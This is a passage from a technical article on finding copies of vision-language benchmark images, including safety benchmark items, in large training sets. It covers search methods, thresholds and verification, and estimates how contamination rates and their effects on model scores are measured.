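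| Redrawing by a generative model | Probably miss the copy if its contents move | Agree weakly with human ratings | Use a detector trained on generated images and record the degree of similarity |

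## Searching a large dataset and confirming the matches

A safety benchmark rarely has more than a few thousand images, while a training set may have a billion. It is therefore easiest to hold the test images in memory and read through the training images once:

1. Compute a descriptor for every test image, and for any mirrored, rotated or cropped versions.
2. Read the training images in batches, compute a descriptor for each, and compare it with all the test descriptors.
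3. For each test image, keep a list of the most similar training images so far, with their identifiers and text.
4. Discard the pairs below a threshold.
5. Run a slower, more precise comparison on the remaining pairs.
6. Check the results by eye, or a random sample of them if there are too many.

The list in step 3 needs more than one entry per test image, because the most similar training image may be a lookalike and a real copy may rank second. Copies can also have different text. One copy of the bleach photograph may have a plain caption and another a refusal, and the evaluator needs to see both. Keeping 20 neighbours for each of 2,000 test images produces only 40,000 records. A developer who wants to delete every copy of a popular meme needs a range search instead, which returns every image above the threshold, however many there are.

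### Storage and computation for a billion images

An SSCD descriptor has 512 numbers, so the descriptors for 2,000 test images take up about 4 megabytes. Comparing them with a billion training descriptors takes 2,000 × 1,000,000,000 × 512, or about 10¹⁵, multiplications and as many additions. A graphics processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second could do this in about 20 seconds, although moving the data would take more time.

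Computing the training descriptors takes far longer. If one processor handles 1,000 images a second, a billion images take 11.6 days, or just under three hours on 100 processors. The images also have to be fetched, and at an average of 100 kilobytes each, they total 100 terabytes.

An evaluator who checks only one benchmark can discard each training descriptor after comparing it. A developer who expects to check many benchmarks against the same training data should store the descriptors, because recomputing them would take up most of the computation in each later check. Storing each number in one byte instead of four shrinks a billion SSCD descriptors from about 2 terabytes to 512 gigabytes.

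Product quantisation compresses descriptors further by cutting each one into short pieces and storing the index of the closest entry to each piece in a list of typical pieces. If each list has 256 entries, an index takes up one byte, so a descriptor of 512 numbers cut into 64 pieces takes up 64 bytes, and a billion descriptors take up 64 gigabytes. Similarities computed from compressed descriptors are approximate, so the search should use a slightly looser threshold and then recompute the similarity of the resulting pairs at full precision.

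### Approximate nearest-neighbour search

Exact, or brute-force, search compares every test image with every training image. Approximate search skips most of these comparisons but may miss some neighbours. The usual tool is Faiss, an open-source library from Meta, described in detail in *The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024). Faiss only searches descriptors, so the evaluator has to compute them with another program, such as SSCD.

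For very large collections, Faiss groups similar descriptors into clusters and stores the average of each cluster, called its centroid. To search for a test image, it finds the few centroids closest to the test descriptor and compares the test image only with the members of those clusters. If there are *N* training images in *K* equal clusters and the search visits *P* of them, the number of comparisons is

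*K* + *P* · *N*/*K*,

which is smallest when *K* = √(*PN*). With a billion images and 16 visited clusters, the best *K* is about 126,000, and each test image needs about 253,000 comparisons instead of a billion.

This formula is only a rough guide, because real clusters differ in size and a search with more clusters has to visit more of them to stay accurate. In tests on image features, Douze, Johnson and colleagues found that the best *K* was about 15 to 20 times √*N*, or roughly 470,000 to 630,000 clusters for a billion images. A tenfold increase in the collection made a search about 2.2 times slower if it had to find the true nearest neighbour 90% of the time, and 2.8 times slower at 99%.

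Faiss can also link each descriptor to its neighbours in a graph and follow the links towards the test image. This works well for up to about a million descriptors, but building the graph becomes slow beyond 10 million. Clustering scales much further. Douze, Johnson and colleagues describe an index of 1.5 trillion descriptors, compressed to 54 bytes each, that answers a query in about a second across 20 servers.

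However, an approximate index saves little time when checking a single benchmark. Building one requires a descriptor for every training image, and once those are computed, an exact search would take only minutes more. An index is useful when a developer keeps the training data and checks each new benchmark against it, or looks for duplicates within the training data itself, where an exact search of a billion images would have to compare about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs.

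The index's errors add to the descriptor's. If SSCD scores 80% of the copies above the similarity threshold and the index fails to return a tenth of those, overall recall is 72%. The loss is probably smaller for lightly edited copies, which tend to fall in the same cluster as the original, and larger for heavy crops and collages.

### Why rare errors produce thousands of false matches

Comparing 2,000 test images with a billion training images involves 2 trillion pairs. A 64-bit hash with a threshold of 10 bits would have a false-match rate of about 1 in 100 million if its bits were independent. At that rate, the search would produce 20,000 false matches. If it also found 300 real copies, its precision would be 300/20,300, or 1.5%.

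That is an average of ten false matches per test image. If they were spread evenly, almost every test image would have at least one, and dropping every flagged image would leave almost none to evaluate on. In practice, false matches tend to concentrate on images with a common layout, such as memes and written requests. Dropping the flagged images would remove most of one kind of test item and change what the benchmark measures.

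Published recall figures often come from a looser threshold than is practical for a search of this size. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that SSCD recovered 71.2% of edited product photographs at a threshold that allowed one false match per 10 million pairs. At that rate, this search would produce 200,000 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but would also find fewer copies.

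Limiting false matches to about 20 by adjusting the threshold alone would require a false-match rate of 1 in 100 billion. An evaluator could hardly confirm such a rate, because that would take hundreds of billions of pairs known not to be copies. A second check of the matched pairs is more practical. If it accepts one in 1,000 of the false matches and 95% of the real ones, 20 false matches and 285 real ones remain from the 20,300 pairs. Precision rises from 1.5% to 93%, and only 15 real matches are lost.

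Someone could also review all 20,300 pairs by eye. At five seconds a pair, this would take about 28 hours, which may be reasonable for one important benchmark but not for dozens.

### Choosing a threshold

Wiedmann and colleagues used a single hand-tuned SSCD threshold of 0.95 for all of FineVision. Their examples show why one threshold can't suit every kind of image. The search correctly matched photographs with light crops or changes in brightness. But charts drawn from the same template with different numbers scored just above the threshold and were wrongly flagged, while copies of hand drawings scored just below it and were missed. Raising the threshold would flag fewer of these charts but miss more drawings, and lowering it would do the opposite.

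Other teams have chosen quite different thresholds. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which presents an image-search model for Vietnamese, also uses SSCD but counts two images as near-duplicates if their similarity score is at least 0.8. Two teams that run the same detector on the same data could report different amounts of contamination, so any reported rate should come with its threshold.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LMMs-Eval*, found it difficult to choose a similarity threshold that worked for all their datasets. Instead, they used a network that converts each picture into a sequence of 32 codes, and flagged two pictures if they shared a run of eight codes, which corresponds to roughly a quarter of the image. The length of the run is still a kind of threshold, and the method flagged visually similar pictures as well as identical ones.

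The threshold can also be derived from the training data. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) compared medical test images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers, using two versions of the general-purpose encoder SigLIP. They took 5,000 of the figures, found the nearest neighbour of each among the rest, and set the threshold so that only the closest 1% of these pairs would pass. This gave thresholds of about 0.982 and 0.985, which are higher than FineVision's 0.95, although scores from different networks aren't directly comparable.

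Xu and colleagues searched for 2,000 paintings as a control and found no matches. But when they inspected all 20 images flagged in SLAKE, a set of questions about medical scans, at most one was a true copy. The other 19 showed the same view of the body in a different patient. Precision was therefore no higher than 5%, despite the strict threshold. The paintings were an easy test because they look nothing like chest X-rays.

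A control for a safety benchmark should resemble the benchmark, including its memes and written requests. The evaluator can make one from images created after the training data was collected. If those images don't reuse older pictures, any match with the training data is false, and the evaluator can use the false matches to set separate thresholds for photographs, memes and pictures of text. Score normalisation has a similar purpose but works image by image.

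### Verifying the candidates

The second check can be slow, because it only has to process the pairs that passed the threshold. The simplest version compares a second hash. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), which describes training data for a reasoning model, flags a pair of images if their 64-bit pHashes differ by at most 4 bits, then confirms the match if their 256-bit hashes differ by at most 10 bits. The longer hash captures finer detail, so it can separate some pictures that share only a broad layout. It doesn't help with cropped copies, because the first hash has usually missed them already.

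*MoLE* (2026) uses a longer sequence of checks for a training set of 63,000 examples. The software first looks for identical files and identical pixels. It then collects candidates with pHash, with dHash, and with DINOv2 descriptors of the whole picture, its centre and its four corners. For each of these six views, it keeps the 20 most similar test images. If a training question is identical to a test question, the software widens the DINOv2 search to the top 100. None of these signals is enough to remove an example, so the software next resizes both pictures to 256 × 256 pixels and compares their proportions, colours and patterns of light and dark.

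Comparing pixels directly rejects lookalikes well, but it can also reject edited copies. *MoLE* allows an average colour difference of 0.055, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum). If a caption covers a tenth of a meme and changes those pixels by 0.6 on average, the overall difference is 0.06, so the pair fails the check even though the rest of the picture is identical. For crops, screenshots and captioned memes, it is better to match small distinctive points in the two pictures and test whether a single shift, rotation and change of scale aligns them.

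Even a thorough search can find overlap only with the benchmarks it includes. *MoLE*'s training set includes 6,300 examples from Hateful Memes, categorized as safety classification, but the search compared the data with five benchmarks that test perception, spatial reasoning and hallucination. It is therefore unknown whether the training set contains copies of memes from a safety benchmark such as VLGuard, which also draws on Hateful Memes.

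The final review by eye is necessary to avoid reporting false matches as contamination, and every candidate can turn out to be a false match. *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (2026) compares three training sets with 2,371 test images, using pHash with a limit of 8 bits. The search flagged 51 images, and a manual review found that none was a copy.

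Reviewers should see each pair of pictures side by side and label it "copy", "not a copy" or "uncertain". They can work faster if the pairs are grouped by training image. Xu and colleagues found that one medical figure was sometimes the nearest neighbour of two different SLAKE images. One picture is unlikely to be the source of several different test images unless it is a collage, so groups with several different test images usually consist of false matches.

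### Estimating precision and recall

If there are too many matches to review, a random sample can be used to estimate precision. Suppose 5,000 pairs remain after verification and a reviewer finds that 300 of 400 sampled pairs are copies. Precision is about 75%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/400), or 2.2 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 71% and 79%. The sample should be random because a reviewer who looks only at the highest-scoring pairs will overestimate precision.

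To estimate recall, the evaluator can plant edited copies of the benchmark's images in the training data and run the entire search, including any approximate index and verification step. The recall for each kind of edit is the share of its planted copies that reach the final list. The evaluator then removes the planted copies from the results.

The planted copies should go through the same processing as the rest of the training data, such as the resizing that Wiedmann and colleagues applied to FineVision. They shouldn't also be used to choose the threshold, since a threshold tuned on certain copies will perform better on those than on others.

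The number of real matches is then approximately

true matches = flagged × precision ÷ recall.

Suppose a search flags 120 of a benchmark's 2,000 images, and a review confirms 90 of them, for a precision of 75%. The planted copies give these results:

| Planted copies | Number | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resized or recompressed | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Cropped, with a caption added | 200 | 150 | 75% |
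| Inside a screenshot | 200 | 60 | 30% |

Overall recall is 406/600, or 68%, so the estimated number of contaminated images is 120 × 0.75 ÷ 0.68, or about 133. The search found 90 of them. The other 43 are still among the 1,880 images in the clean subset.

This estimate depends heavily on which edits are common in the real training data, but the evaluator chose equal numbers of each. If 80% of real copies were merely resized, 15% were cropped and 5% were in screenshots, recall would be 91% and the estimate would fall to 99 images. If half were in screenshots, 30% were cropped and 20% were resized, recall would be 57% and the estimate would rise to 158. Reporting this range is more informative than reporting a single number.

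Test images with several copies in the training data also complicate the calculation. If an image has three copies and the search finds each with a probability of 68%, independently of the others, it finds at least one 97% of the time. Recall per test image is then higher than recall per copy, so dividing by recall per copy overstates the contamination. However, copies of a popular meme often have similar edits, so their chances of being found aren't independent.

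Checking a sample of pairs just below the threshold is a useful cross-check, because any copies found there are real rather than planted. Suppose 4,000 pairs have a similarity between 0.85 and 0.95, and 5 of a random sample of 200 are copies. That suggests about 100 missed copies in this range. This estimate is a minimum for the whole dataset, because it leaves out collages and heavy crops with much lower similarities.

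The correction doesn't work when a search finds nothing, since zero divided by any recall is still zero. The evaluator can instead calculate how likely the search was to miss every copy. If there were *c* copies and the search found each independently with probability *r*, it would miss them all with probability (1 − *r*)ᶜ. The audit that rejected all 51 candidates used pHash, which may have found only about 30% of the groups of copies in a collection of Flickr photographs. At that recall, if there were five copies, the search would miss all of them 17% of the time. The audit's result makes widespread contamination unlikely, but the search could have missed a handful of edited copies.

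### Requiring the text to match as well

Image searches produce many false matches, and some real matches may do little harm. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, deals with both problems by requiring the text to match too. DatologyAI's *20/20 Vision Language Models*, a test of the company's own curation product from May 2026, describes a rule with two stages:

1. The training image must have a DINOv2 cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to a test image.
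2. At least 80% of a test item's word sequences must also occur in the training text.

The rule removes a training example only if it passes both. For the second stage, the software joins the test question and its answer and lists every sequence of four consecutive words, or three if the text has fewer than ten words. It then computes

overlap = (test sequences also found in the training text) ÷ (all test sequences).

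The denominator counts only the test item's sequences so that the score doesn't drop when a training example contains the test question and answer inside a long explanation. Joining the question and answer creates sequences that span both, and these are more specific to the item than a stock question such as "What is the title of this chart?"

After an image match, the software compares the training text with every test item, including those with other images. This matters when several items share a picture, as some do in VLSBench, because the closest image match may be an item with a different question.

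DatologyAI keeps a training example if its image matches but its text doesn't, because datasets often reuse one image with different questions and answers. It considers these examples legitimate training data, which an image-only rule would discard. It also keeps examples with matching text and a different image, because stock questions appear with thousands of unrelated charts.

Some benchmarks, such as those that require a model to locate an object, have too little distinctive text for the second stage. For these, DatologyAI uses the image alone and raises the similarity threshold to at least 0.995. This limits false matches but probably misses many crops and captioned copies. The team adjusted the text thresholds for individual benchmarks with the help of a language model, which judged a sample of the flagged pairs. This sample can reveal false matches but not missed copies, so the team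 can't use it to estimate how much contamination remains.

The company's commercial interest is a reason to treat its results with caution, though it applied the same rule to its curated data and to the uncurated data it used for comparison.

### Why the joint rule can fail on safety items

On a capability benchmark, different questions about the same picture usually have different answers. For example, learning the colour of a bottle's cap doesn't teach a model how many bottles there are. This makes DatologyAI's reason for keeping examples with the same picture but a different question plausible for these benchmarks, although a detailed caption can answer many questions at once.

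Safety items are different because one response, a refusal, is acceptable for almost any harmful request about a picture. Suppose a test item pairs the photograph of bleach with "Should I drink all of this?" and lists "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" as the expected answer. Ignoring punctuation, the two sentences have 14 words and 11 sequences of four words. The table applies the rule to four possible training examples that use the same photograph:

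| Training question | Training answer | Overlap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am going to drink all of this. | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | 9/11 (82%) | Remove |
| Which cleaner makes a toxic gas with it? | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | 5/11 (45%) | Keep |
| I am going to drink all of this. | No, bleach is poisonous and could kill you. | 1/11 (9%) | Keep |
| What colour is the cap? | White. | 0/11 (0%) | Keep |

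The first and third examples describe the same dangerous plan, and both train the model to respond safely to it. The rule removes one and keeps the other because their answers are worded differently. It also keeps the second example, which trains the model in the behaviour being tested by pairing the photograph with the exact refusal that counts as correct on the test.

Only the fourth example, which is image-only contamination, clearly fits DatologyAI's reasoning.

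Many safety benchmarks have no expected answer, only a rule for judging responses, so the overlap depends on the question alone, which may be very short. For example, "Should I drink all of this?" has four three-word sequences, and "I am going to drink all of this" contains two of them. This 50% overlap is too low for removal, even though MSTS uses the two phrasings as versions of the same test item.

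Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because stock refusals appear throughout safety training data. *M3OPD-Reasoner* treats any word sequence found in more than 20 training examples as a template and requires much higher overlap when templates count towards the match. Most stock refusals would be templates under that rule, so they would add little evidence. Its text search also skips questions shorter than 50 characters, and the bleach question has 27. Its image check is separate, so it could still catch a copy of the photograph.

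For a safety benchmark, the second stage should compare behaviour instead of wording. After the evaluator confirms an image match, a person or a language model can label the training answer as a refusal or warning, help with a harmful request, or an ordinary description. A refusal or warning counts as joint contamination however it is worded. So does help with a harmful request, although training on it would probably make the model look less safe. An ordinary description counts as image-only contamination. If one photograph appears with both refusals and help with harmful requests, the evaluator should record both.

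How strict to be also depends on who is searching. A developer who removes every matching training image may lose useful examples, which is DatologyAI's concern. An evaluator who only wants a clean subset can exclude every test image with a confirmed copy, whatever text came with the copy, without losing any training data. This makes the benchmark smaller, but the labels let the evaluator compare scores on images paired with refusals in training, images paired with ordinary descriptions, and images with no known copy.

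## How much overlap has been found and what it does to scores

Published contamination rates for image datasets range from well under 1% to 84%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted and how they searched. Nearly all the rates concern capability benchmarks, so they are only a rough guide to safety benchmarks.

### Two rates with the same name

A "contamination rate" can mean the share of training images that match a test set, or the share of test images that have a match in the training data. Developers need the first figure to know how many training images decontamination would remove, while anyone deciding whether to trust a score needs the second.

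Suppose a benchmark has *T* images, a share *p* of them have copies in a training set of *N* images, and each of those has *c* copies on average. Then

training share = *p* · *T* · *c* / *N*.

If FineVision's 17.3 million images included one copy of each of VLSBench's 1,957 images, 100% of the test images would appear in the training data, but the copies would make up only 0.011% of it. If FineVision instead contained 100,000 copies of one VLSBench image and none of the others, the copies would make up 0.58% of the training data, and 0.05% of the test images would appear in it.

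Searching only a sample of the training data also affects the two shares differently. A random 1% sample should have about the same training share as the whole dataset. But if each contaminated test image has one copy in the training data, the sample will contain only about 1% of those copies, so the measured test share will be about 100 times too small.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs used to compare image classifiers, each have 10,000 test images. All of these came from a larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, so the test share is 100%. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes removing the copies from the larger collection before training on it. The researchers compared pixels, then applied two measures of visual similarity, and removed about 24,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 60,000 for CIFAR-100, or 0.03%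 and 0.08% of the collection. They also discuss a looser definition of near-duplicate, under which nearly 14 million images, or about 17% of the collection, are duplicates of 10,000 test images.

### Early measurements

CIFAR also has duplicates across its own training and test splits. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's have near-duplicates in the corresponding training set. The researchers replaced those test images with new ones. Another team had put the figure for CIFAR-10 at 8%, and a later search found duplicates that the replacement had missed. Whitton's *Watertight Data Splits* (2025), a poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports enough further duplicates to raise the original count by 68% for CIFAR-10 and 4% for CIFAR-100. Since searches missed duplicates even among CIFAR-10's 60,000 images, a single search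 of a billion images probably misses some too.

Other researchers looked for overlap between separate datasets. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) compared ImageNet's training images with the test images of 12 smaller datasets and found that the share of test images with a match ranged from 0% to 2.29%. The researchers set the matching threshold low enough to miss very few copies, which let in some false matches, so they treat these rates as a worst case. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) describes a similar search of JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million images. Fewer than 50,000 of those training images (below 0.02%) matched an image in any of the team's test sets.

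OpenAI ran a much broader check for CLIP, its network that matches pictures with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compared 35 test sets with CLIP's 400 million training images, using a duplicate detector built for the purpose. The median overlap was 2.2% of a test set's images, and the mean was 3.2%. The highest was 21.5%, for Country211, which tests whether a model can tell which country a photograph was taken in. Its pictures came from a Flickr collection that had also supplied part of CLIP's training data.

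*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) describes a simpler check for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on the LAION datasets. The team counted a test image as a duplicate only if its pHash was identical to that of an image in LAION-400M. According to *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025), this check flagged 1% to 5% of test images. Requiring identical hashes would have missed most cropped copies.

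### Cleaning web-scale datasets

Web collections also contain many copies of their own images. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023) reports that about 700 million images in that dataset, roughly a third, are duplicates. A test image in a web crawl may therefore appear many times, which raises the share of training images that match a test image without changing the share of test images that have a match.

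*DataComp* (2023), a project that compares ways of selecting training data, removed images that matched its evaluation sets before releasing its image pool. It used the winning network from the descriptor track of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge and flagged about 2.8% of the downloaded images, or 28 million per billion. The evaluation sets had about 700,000 images in total, so there were on average about 40 matches per test image for every billion downloads. A few very common pictures probably account for many of these matches, so the 2.8% figure is a poor guide to how many test images had copies.

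*DINOv2* (2023), the paper on the general-purpose network, started with 1.3 billion web images. It used SSCD to group similar images and kept one from each group. It then discarded any group that matched an image in its evaluation datasets, including their training splits. For this step it lowered the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 0.45, which removes more images.

Other teams have used the same detector with much higher thresholds. *GPIC* (2026), which presents a collection of freely licensed images, reports that the threshold strongly affects how many images a search removes. Its developers removed only clear duplicates because images with suitable licences are costly to collect.

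| Dataset or model | SSCD threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.45 | Remove matches with evaluation datasets |
| MONET | 0.75 | Remove duplicates within the collection |
| ViCLIP-OT | 0.80 | Find test images in the training data |
| FineVision | 0.95 | Find training images that match a test set |
| GPIC | 0.9625 | Remove clear duplicates within the collection |

Since Aubin and colleagues found that pairs above 0.75 were consistently near-duplicates, FineVision's threshold of 0.95 probably missed many edited photographs.

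### Rates in current training data

Wiedmann and colleagues compared FineVision and three other open training sets with the images in 66 benchmarks. The table gives the share of each training set's images that matched a benchmark image, and the approximate number of images this represents.

| Training set | Images | Training share | Matching images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 61,000 |
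| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 124,000 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 54,000 |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 176,000 |

FineVision has the lowest rate but the most matching images (176,000), because it is much larger than the other datasets. Some of those images may be copies of the same test image, so neither the rate nor the count shows whether FineVision contaminates more or fewer test images than the others do.

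In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, DatologyAI reports that 0.19% of training examples matched one of 62 benchmarks in both image and text. VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, matched 0.071% of the examples, and MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, matched 0.064%. In a training set of about 10 million examples, 0.064% is about 6,400, slightly more than the 6,141 questions in MathVista. The 0.19% rate doesn't show whether DatologyAI's data was cleaner than FineVision, because Wiedmann and colleagues counted all image matches regardless of text and used a different detector.

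A few audits report the share of test images that have copies in the training data, which is more useful for judging a score. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026) describes such an audit for a model trained on three public web datasets. The team found 1,195 candidate pairs using DataComp's detector and threshold, then checked them by eye. Only 15 of the 25,417 test images (0.06%) had a real copy. Counting every candidate as a copy could have put the rate as high as 4.7%.

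DataComp's developers had measured 90% precision at this threshold, but little more than 1% of the candidates in the audit were real matches. A precision figure from one dataset therefore can't replace checking the matches in another.

Overlap rates can be very high when a training set and a test share a source. *ViCLIP-OT* reports that SSCD, at a threshold of 0.8, matched 71.9% of the test images in KTVIC, a Vietnamese captioning dataset, to images in a different Vietnamese training set. The same search found no matches for Crossmodal-3600, another test. Zhang and colleagues found overlaps above 20% between the LLaVA models' training data and several benchmarks, including ChartQA, VQAv2 and GQA. They confirmed that LLaVA's training data included those benchmarks' training splits.

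### Where the 84% figure comes from

Yang and colleagues found the highest rate of overlap when they compared three capability benchmarks (SEEDBench, MMBench and MME) with three training sets (CC3M, COCO's captioned images and a 100-million-image part of LAION). In the pair with the most overlap, 84.46% of the test images had a match in the training set. They also asked GPT-4 whether the matched training image's caption was enough to answer the test question. By this measure, contamination reached 33.13%.

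Part of the gap between 84.46% and FineVision's 1.02% arises because the first is a share of test images and the second is a share of training images. The detector probably accounts for much of the rest. Yang and colleagues used a CLIP threshold of 0.9, which can also match separate photographs of similar things. In *DataComp*'s tests, CLIP needed a threshold of 0.96 to reach 90% precision, and it then found only 2% of the copies, while the copy detector found 80% at the same precision. A CLIP threshold low enough to catch most copies will also flag many images that are not copies.

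Two studies that searched LAION-400M for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images show how much the measured overlap depends on the settings. Ramos and colleagues matched about 4.6% of the images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, matched 0.14%, about 33 times fewer. Both teams used versions of CLIP, but Ramos and colleagues accepted a similarity of 0.95 or more, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues required two descriptors to be within a distance of 0.05. If this is Euclidean distance between unit vectors, it is equivalent to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99875 (1 − 0.05²/2).

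The lower rate probably misses many edited copies, and the higher one includes images that are not copies. Ramos and colleagues say their near-identical matches often show the same person or object in a different pose, which would make them separate photographs. They tested their threshold on Flickr photographs and found at most about two false matches per 10 million pairs. But LAION-400M has about 407 million images, so at that rate each test image would have about 85 false matches. The real error rate in LAION must be far lower, because most test images had no match at all, but the Flickr test can't show how many of the matches are real copies.

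Even with this method, Ramos and colleagues found no test set with more than 10.67% of its images in LAION-400M, which is four times the size of the sample used by Yang and colleagues. The two studies used different test sets, however, and some of the overlap Yang and colleagues found may be real. SEEDBench's developers took many of its images from CC3M, so a copy detector should also find a high rate of overlap between those two. Rerunning the nine comparisons with SSCD and checking a sample of the matches by eye would show how much of the 84% is real.

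### Comparing copied and clean test items

The cheapest way to estimate the effect on a score is to split the test set after training and compare the results. The CLIP team calculated accuracy on the overlapping images, on the clean subset and on the whole test set. If *o* is the test share, then

accuracy on all images − accuracy on clean images = *o* × (accuracy on overlapping images − accuracy on clean images).

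The largest increase in a whole-set score was 0.6 percentage points, on Birdsnap, a test of recognising bird species in which 12.1% of the images overlapped. Dividing 0.6 by 0.121 shows that CLIP was about 5 points more accurate on the overlapping images than on the rest. The overall score can therefore change little even when accuracy on the overlapping images is considerably different.

On Country211, where 21.5% of the images overlapped, the score rose by only 0.2 points, which implies a difference of about 1 point between overlapping and clean images. The team found that many of the training captions didn't include where the photograph was taken. This image-only contamination gave CLIP little help with the test question.

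Comparing accuracy on overlapping and non-overlapping images assumes that the two groups are equally difficult, which may not be true. In Kinetics-700, a test based on video frames, many of the overlapping images were entirely black, and CLIP's accuracy on the overlapping group was about 20 points lower. The CLIP team also couldn't check how many copies its detector had missed, and missed copies can make the difference in accuracy look smaller.

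The BiT team also found that results barely changed when it removed near-duplicates from its test sets after training. In the 2026 audit that confirmed 15 copies, removing them changed average scores by at most 0.02 points, though removing so few images could hardly have had a larger effect.

Ramos and colleagues found larger differences when they tested OpenCLIP on ImageNet's validation images:

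| Test images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.2% |
| Identical match in LAION-400M | 271 | 60.2% |
| Near-identical match in LAION-400M | 2,281 | 67.7% |
| All except the near-identical matches | 47,719 | 53.5% |

Ramos and colleagues take this as evidence that training on the matched images helped the model. But if memorisation were the main cause, the identical images should show the largest benefit, and accuracy is higher on the near-identical ones. Images with near-duplicates on the web may simply show common objects in typical poses, which are easier to recognise. They also tested random groups of the same sizes and found accuracy close to the overall figure. This rules out sample size as the explanation, but not differences in difficulty.

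Their caption-matching test gives stronger evidence of memorisation. OpenCLIP ranked the correct caption first for 45.6% of photographs with an identical match and 36.0% of those without one. For near-identical matches, the figures were 34.9% with a match and 33.1% without, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated samples.

Contamination can also lower a score. ImageNet has 789 validation images with identical matches in its own training set, and 778 of them have a different label there. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, predicted the validation label for only 29% of those 778 images, compared with 80% of all validation images. It was right on all 11 images whose labels agreed. Ramos and colleagues conclude that the classifier had memorised the training labels. But some of these images may contain two objects, which would make either label reasonable and the validation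 label hard to predict even without contamination.

Near-identical matches show the same pattern with larger effects. ResNet-50 scored 96% on the 812 images whose training match had the same label and 31% on the 868 whose match had a different one. The average for the whole group was 62%, which hides both effects. A safety evaluation could have the same problem if some of its test photographs appear in training paired with refusals and others paired with answers that help with harmful requests.

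### Retraining without the matches

A more direct approach is to remove the matching images from the training data, train a new model and compare it with the original. Wiedmann and colleagues did this with a vision-language model of 460 million parameters. Its average score on 11 capability benchmarks fell by 1.6 points when the training set was FineVision, 2.7 when it was LLaVA-OneVision, 2.8 when it was The Cauldron and 3.7 when it was Cambrian-7M. FineVision's lead over Cambrian-7M, the next best training set, grew from 5.1 points to about 7.2.

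These drops are larger than the effects the CLIP team found, but the two experiments measure different things. CLIP was trained on pictures with web captions, which often contained no information about the test question. The datasets in the retraining experiment contain questions and answers, so some of the matches are more likely to be joint contamination.

Training on copied test items can also improve a model's answers to clean ones. Suppose a model trains on a tenth of a benchmark's questions and learns to answer in one word, as the benchmark requires. Its score will rise on the other nine-tenths too. Comparing scores on copied and clean items would miss this improvement because it affects both groups, but retraining the model without the copied items would reveal it.

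Retraining can also overstate the effect of contamination, because removing matches removes useful training data. For example, the search flagged some charts only because they shared a template with a test chart, and training on those charts is a legitimate way to learn to read charts. Wiedmann and colleagues found that FineVision's matches were concentrated in a few subsets, so removing the matches could take away much of the training data for a particular kind of question.

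Differences between training runs may also explain some of the drop. DatologyAI trained 2-billion-parameter models several times with different random seeds. With the uncurated data, scores on individual capabilities had an average standard deviation of 2.47 points. If scores on Wiedmann and colleagues' 11 benchmarks varied independently by the same amount, the average score would have a standard deviation of 2.47/√11, or 0.74 points, and the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.05 points. A drop of 1.6 points could then be partly due to chance, though chance is unlikely to explain drops with all four datasets.

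Wiedmann and colleagues don't report a control in which they removed the same number of images at random. Such a control would show how much of the drop comes from having less data and from variation between runs. However, removing 1% of a large dataset at random would probably have little effect, so a second control should remove unflagged images from the same subsets, with similar subjects and kinds of question. The effect of contamination is then approximately

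drop after removing matches − drop after removing similar images that don't match.

If removing FineVision's matches lowers the score by 1.6 points and removing similar images lowers it by 1.0, contamination accounts for about 0.6 points. Each version needs several training runs, because a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### Removing lookalikes from LAION

CLIP models are unusually good at recognising objects in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and in ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and other artistic versions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran a more carefully controlled retraining experiment to test whether this was mainly because LAION contains images very similar to those in the tests.

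Researchers started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each drawing in the test set, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that one. This left LAION no more similar to the test set than ImageNet was. They did the same for other test sets and trained a CLIP model from scratch each time.

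| Images removed from training | Number removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Close to ImageNet's validation set | 0.4 million | 68.6% | 49.6% | 72.7% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

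Removing the images close to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on the drawings but by only 0.3 on ordinary photographs, so the loss came mainly from having fewer images like the drawings, not from a generally weaker model. Accuracy on the drawings was still 44.8%. Models trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on photographs would normally score about 14% on the drawings. Most of CLIP's advantage must therefore have another cause, such as the size and variety of LAION.

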